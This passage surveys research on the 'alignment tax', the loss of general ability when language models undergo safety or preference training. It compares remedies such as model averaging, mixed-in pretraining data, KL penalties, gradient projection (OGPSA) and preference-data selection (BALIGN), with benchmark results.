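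Huang and colleagues repeated the test on two other reasoning models built from the same Qwen model. DirectRefusal lowered each model's GPQA score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's score by only 1 point, perhaps because a larger DeepSeek-R1 model had produced the SafeChain answers, which made them similar to the smaller model's own outputs. SafeChain lowered LIMO-32B's score by 8 points and did not make it safer, as its share of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

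Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Their experiments used one learning rate and no retain data, so they don't establish that. The SafeChain paper had also reported that its data improved reasoning on some benchmarks.

### Mixing in general data and staying close to the starting model

The remedies for the alignment tax closely resemble retain losses. When Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI encountered the problem in 2022 while training InstructGPT, they mixed updates on pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. This is a cross-entropy retain loss with the original training data as the retain set. Few outside developers could copy it, because it requires access to that data.

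Lin and colleagues could add pretraining text during alignment because the training data for OpenLLaMA is public. They added up to four times as much pretraining text as alignment data, about 1.6 billion tokens. That is about a thousandth of the full set's 1.2 trillion tokens, and they suggest that the sample contained too little text to preserve some abilities. Adding this text worked better than their preferred remedy on reading comprehension, but not on common sense or translation.

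That preferred remedy, model averaging, needs no retain data. If $\theta_0$ stands for the weights before preference training and $\theta$ for the weights after it, the developer uses

$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta$$

With $\alpha=0.2$, the model keeps only a fifth of the change. Lin and colleagues report that this setting reduced the tax without hurting alignment, and that averaging balanced the two better than nearly every alternative they tried, including early stopping and penalties on weight changes. They also tested a refined version that averages some layers more than others. On the chat model Zephyr-7B, it raised reading comprehension scores from 37.5 to 38.9 and translation scores from 36.6 to 37.2. The model also won 9.3% of comparisons against GPT-4, up from 8.1%.

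The KL penalty towards the starting model is the other standard remedy, and it works differently here from a KL retain loss. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for RLHF, the developer subtracts a penalty from the reward $r$ for each answer $a$:

$$\tilde r(x,a)=r(x,a)-\eta\log\frac{p_\theta(a\mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(a\mid x)}$$

The model generates $a$ itself in response to an alignment prompt. The PPO penalty therefore covers free generation, which ordinary retain losses don't. But it applies only to the prompts whose responses training is trying to change, so it doesn't directly protect translation. In unlearning, a penalty on the prompts being changed would directly oppose the forgetting, so developers have to apply it to separate retain text.

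Lin and colleagues found that a stronger penalty reduced forgetting somewhat, though averaging did better. The model still needed some penalty. In more than 20 runs, when $\eta$ was below 0.05, the model collapsed before it reached the highest reward, suddenly refusing to answer or replying in incomplete sentences. Strong pressure on a reward can therefore cause collapse, as gradient ascent can.

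### Safety training as continual learning

Continual learning studies how a network can learn new tasks without losing earlier ones. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that safety training is a difficult case of continual learning because both the data and the objective change between stages. They attribute part of the alignment tax, the loss of general ability caused by safety training, to overlap between the safety gradient and directions that support general ability. They say the choice of data, the refusal threshold and the optimiser may also contribute.

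Their method, OGPSA, removes that overlap by projection:

1. Take small samples of general data, each representing one ability. The main version uses about 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on each sample.
3. Subtract from each safety gradient its parts along those directions, then update the weights.
4. Recompute the directions regularly (every 5 steps for DPO, every 30 for supervised training).

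The GRU projection for unlearning changes a gradient only when following it would raise the retain loss. OGPSA removes the part of the gradient that overlaps with the gradients on general data, even when that part would have lowered the losses on that data. To first order, this keeps those losses constant, so it prevents improvement as well as harm.

Sun and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 safety examples, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO. The next table compares remedies. StrongReject measures how well a model resists harmful prompts, IFEval measures how well it follows precise instructions, and SimpleQA measures how well it recalls obscure facts. Higher scores are better on all three.

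| Training | StrongReject | MMLU | IFEval | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 56.6 | 71.1 | 67.3 | 1.9 |
| Supervised training, then DPO | 99.9 | 69.0 | 43.3 | 0.3 |
| With weight averaging | 83.3 | 70.2 | 62.1 | 1.0 |
| With 10,000 general examples mixed in | 75.7 | 66.7 | 59.2 | 4.1 |
| With OGPSA | 94.5 | 70.0 | 57.7 | 3.3 |

As in unlearning, MMLU reflects little of the damage from safety training, falling by 2 points while instruction-following fell by 24. OGPSA recovered 14 of the 24 points and kept most of the safety gain. Averaging recovered 19 points but lost more of the safety gain. Mixing in general data caused a similar loss of safety, and in a run with DPO alone it cancelled the safety training almost completely, with a StrongReject score of 57.3.

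The headline figures exaggerate the method's advantage. Sun and colleagues average the relative change on ten benchmarks, four of them safety tests, and report that OGPSA raised this average from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama and from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen2.5-7B. The original Llama model answered only 1.9% of SimpleQA questions correctly, so tiny changes in that score have a large effect on the average. OGPSA raised the score from 0.3% to 3.3%, which adds about 16 points to the average, more than the whole 13.3-point improvement on Llama. Sun and colleagues recommend reading the average alongside the individual scores, which do favour their method over unprotected training.

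OGPSA depends on its samples much as unlearning depends on its retain set. When Qwen was trained with DPO, protecting only the helpfulness direction left SimpleQA at 1.9%, compared with 3.3% before training. Protecting only truthfulness kept SimpleQA at 3.2% but lowered the instruction-following score from 64.3 to 61.7. Protecting both directions gave scores of 3.4% and 63.4. Supervised training on Qwen took just under 3 hours with OGPSA, just over 4 with mixed-in data, and less than 2 with no protection.

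Other remedies limit which weights safety training changes or which examples it uses. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* describes RPSA, which freezes the weights that matter most for reasoning. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) selects safety examples of moderate difficulty and trains with rewards that a program can check.

### Choosing the preference data

Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, ask which training examples cause the damage. Their method, BALIGN, gives each preference pair a risk score with three parts:

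- **Reference margin:** how strongly the starting model already favours one of the two answers, per token. If it already favours the right one, training changes the weights for little benefit. If it strongly favours the wrong one, correcting it takes a large change.
- **Length difference:** the gap in tokens between the two answers. A large gap lets length dominate the gradient.
- **Word overlap:** how much vocabulary the pair shares with general benchmark data.

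To check each part, they split a data set of human preferences into fifths by risk and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each fifth with DPO. They measured forgetting as the drop in average score on five tests of knowledge, instruction-following, reasoning, code and mathematics. Between the lowest-risk and highest-risk fifths, the drop rose from 0.1 to 3.5 points for the reference margin and from 0.4 to 2.2 for length difference. Word overlap showed no trend (1.0 and 0.9), although Kim and colleagues' theory implies that shared vocabulary makes gradients interfere. Overlap did predict how well the model learned the preferences, with gains of 3.8 points in the fifth with the least overlap and 1.7 in the fifth with the most.

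Training on the full harmlessness data lowered Llama's average ability from 76.9 to 71.4. Training on only 5% of the data lowered it to 75.8 when the sample was random and to 75.9 when BALIGN selected it. Most of the protection thus came from using less data. Selection mainly improved alignment, measured by ranking accuracy, which was 45.3% before training, 53.9% with the full data, 52.3% with the random sample and 56.1% with the selected one. In the ECHO experiment, ranking accuracy stayed up even though the generated text collapsed. A general collapse would probably have shown up here, because three of the five ability tests require written answers.

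Preference training can use many interchangeable examples to teach the same preference, so a developer can discard the riskiest 95%. A developer unlearning a fact cannot drop that fact from the forget set. Forget sets also consist largely of text to which the model already assigns a high probability, and lowering that probability takes a large change to the model.

### Training stages that improve a model

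An average score can hide losses that gains on other questions offset. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore count individual questions. *Forgetting* is the share $F$ of all questions that the model answered correctly before a training stage and wrongly after it. *Backward transfer* is the share that went the other way. Since guessing also produces such changes, they subtract the amount expected by chance. With $k$ answer options and accuracies $a$ before and $a'$ after the stage, the corrected forgetting is

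$$F_{\text{true}}=\max\left(F-\frac{1-a}{k-1}\,(1-a'),\;0\right)$$

A model could score 60% on a four-option test both before and after training even though 10% of the questions went from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right. Chance accounts for about 5.3 points of each shift, so the model really lost correct answers on about 4.7% of the questions and gained them on as many. Unlearning could likewise cause a model to lose correct answers on some MMLU questions and gain them on others while its score stays the same.

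Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 pairs of models, before and after a training stage, on about 100 sets of questions. They call forgetting low below 10% and high above 20%. Instruction tuning, which teaches a raw model to follow requests, caused low to moderate forgetting and clearly improved mathematics. The forgetting was greatest on questions about culture and general knowledge. Training raw models to reason improved mathematics and logic more, and caused little forgetting except in culture and knowledge. Larger models generally forgot less.

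Some of these changes reflect how easily a test can draw out a model's knowledge. Base models need carefully designed prompts, so part of the gain from instruction tuning comes from making the model easier to test. Losses can be superficial too, as when some models trained on code wrote their answers inside Python programs or gave a number when the test asked for a letter.

The breadth of the training data mattered, as it does for retain sets. Models trained on a wide mix of reasoning problems had small to moderate forgetting and moderate gains, while the OpenCodeReasoner models, trained only on code, forgot a lot and gained little. Weight averaging was less reliable than in Lin and colleagues' experiments. Mixing in even a little of the original weights made two of three models worse, possibly because their weights had moved further during training.

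These results are evidence against the idea that every round of fine-tuning must reduce a model's general abilities. They don't show that safety training is harmless, because Harmon and colleagues did not measure its effect separately. The nearest comparison comes from s1.1 and LIMO, two of the model families that Huang and colleagues used. Harmon and colleagues found that the small reasoning data sets used to train these models caused minimal forgetting and large gains on mathematics problems with written answers. When Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned s1.1-32B on 1,000 refusals, its average reasoning score fell by 31 points, so the content of the examples evidently mattered more than their small number.
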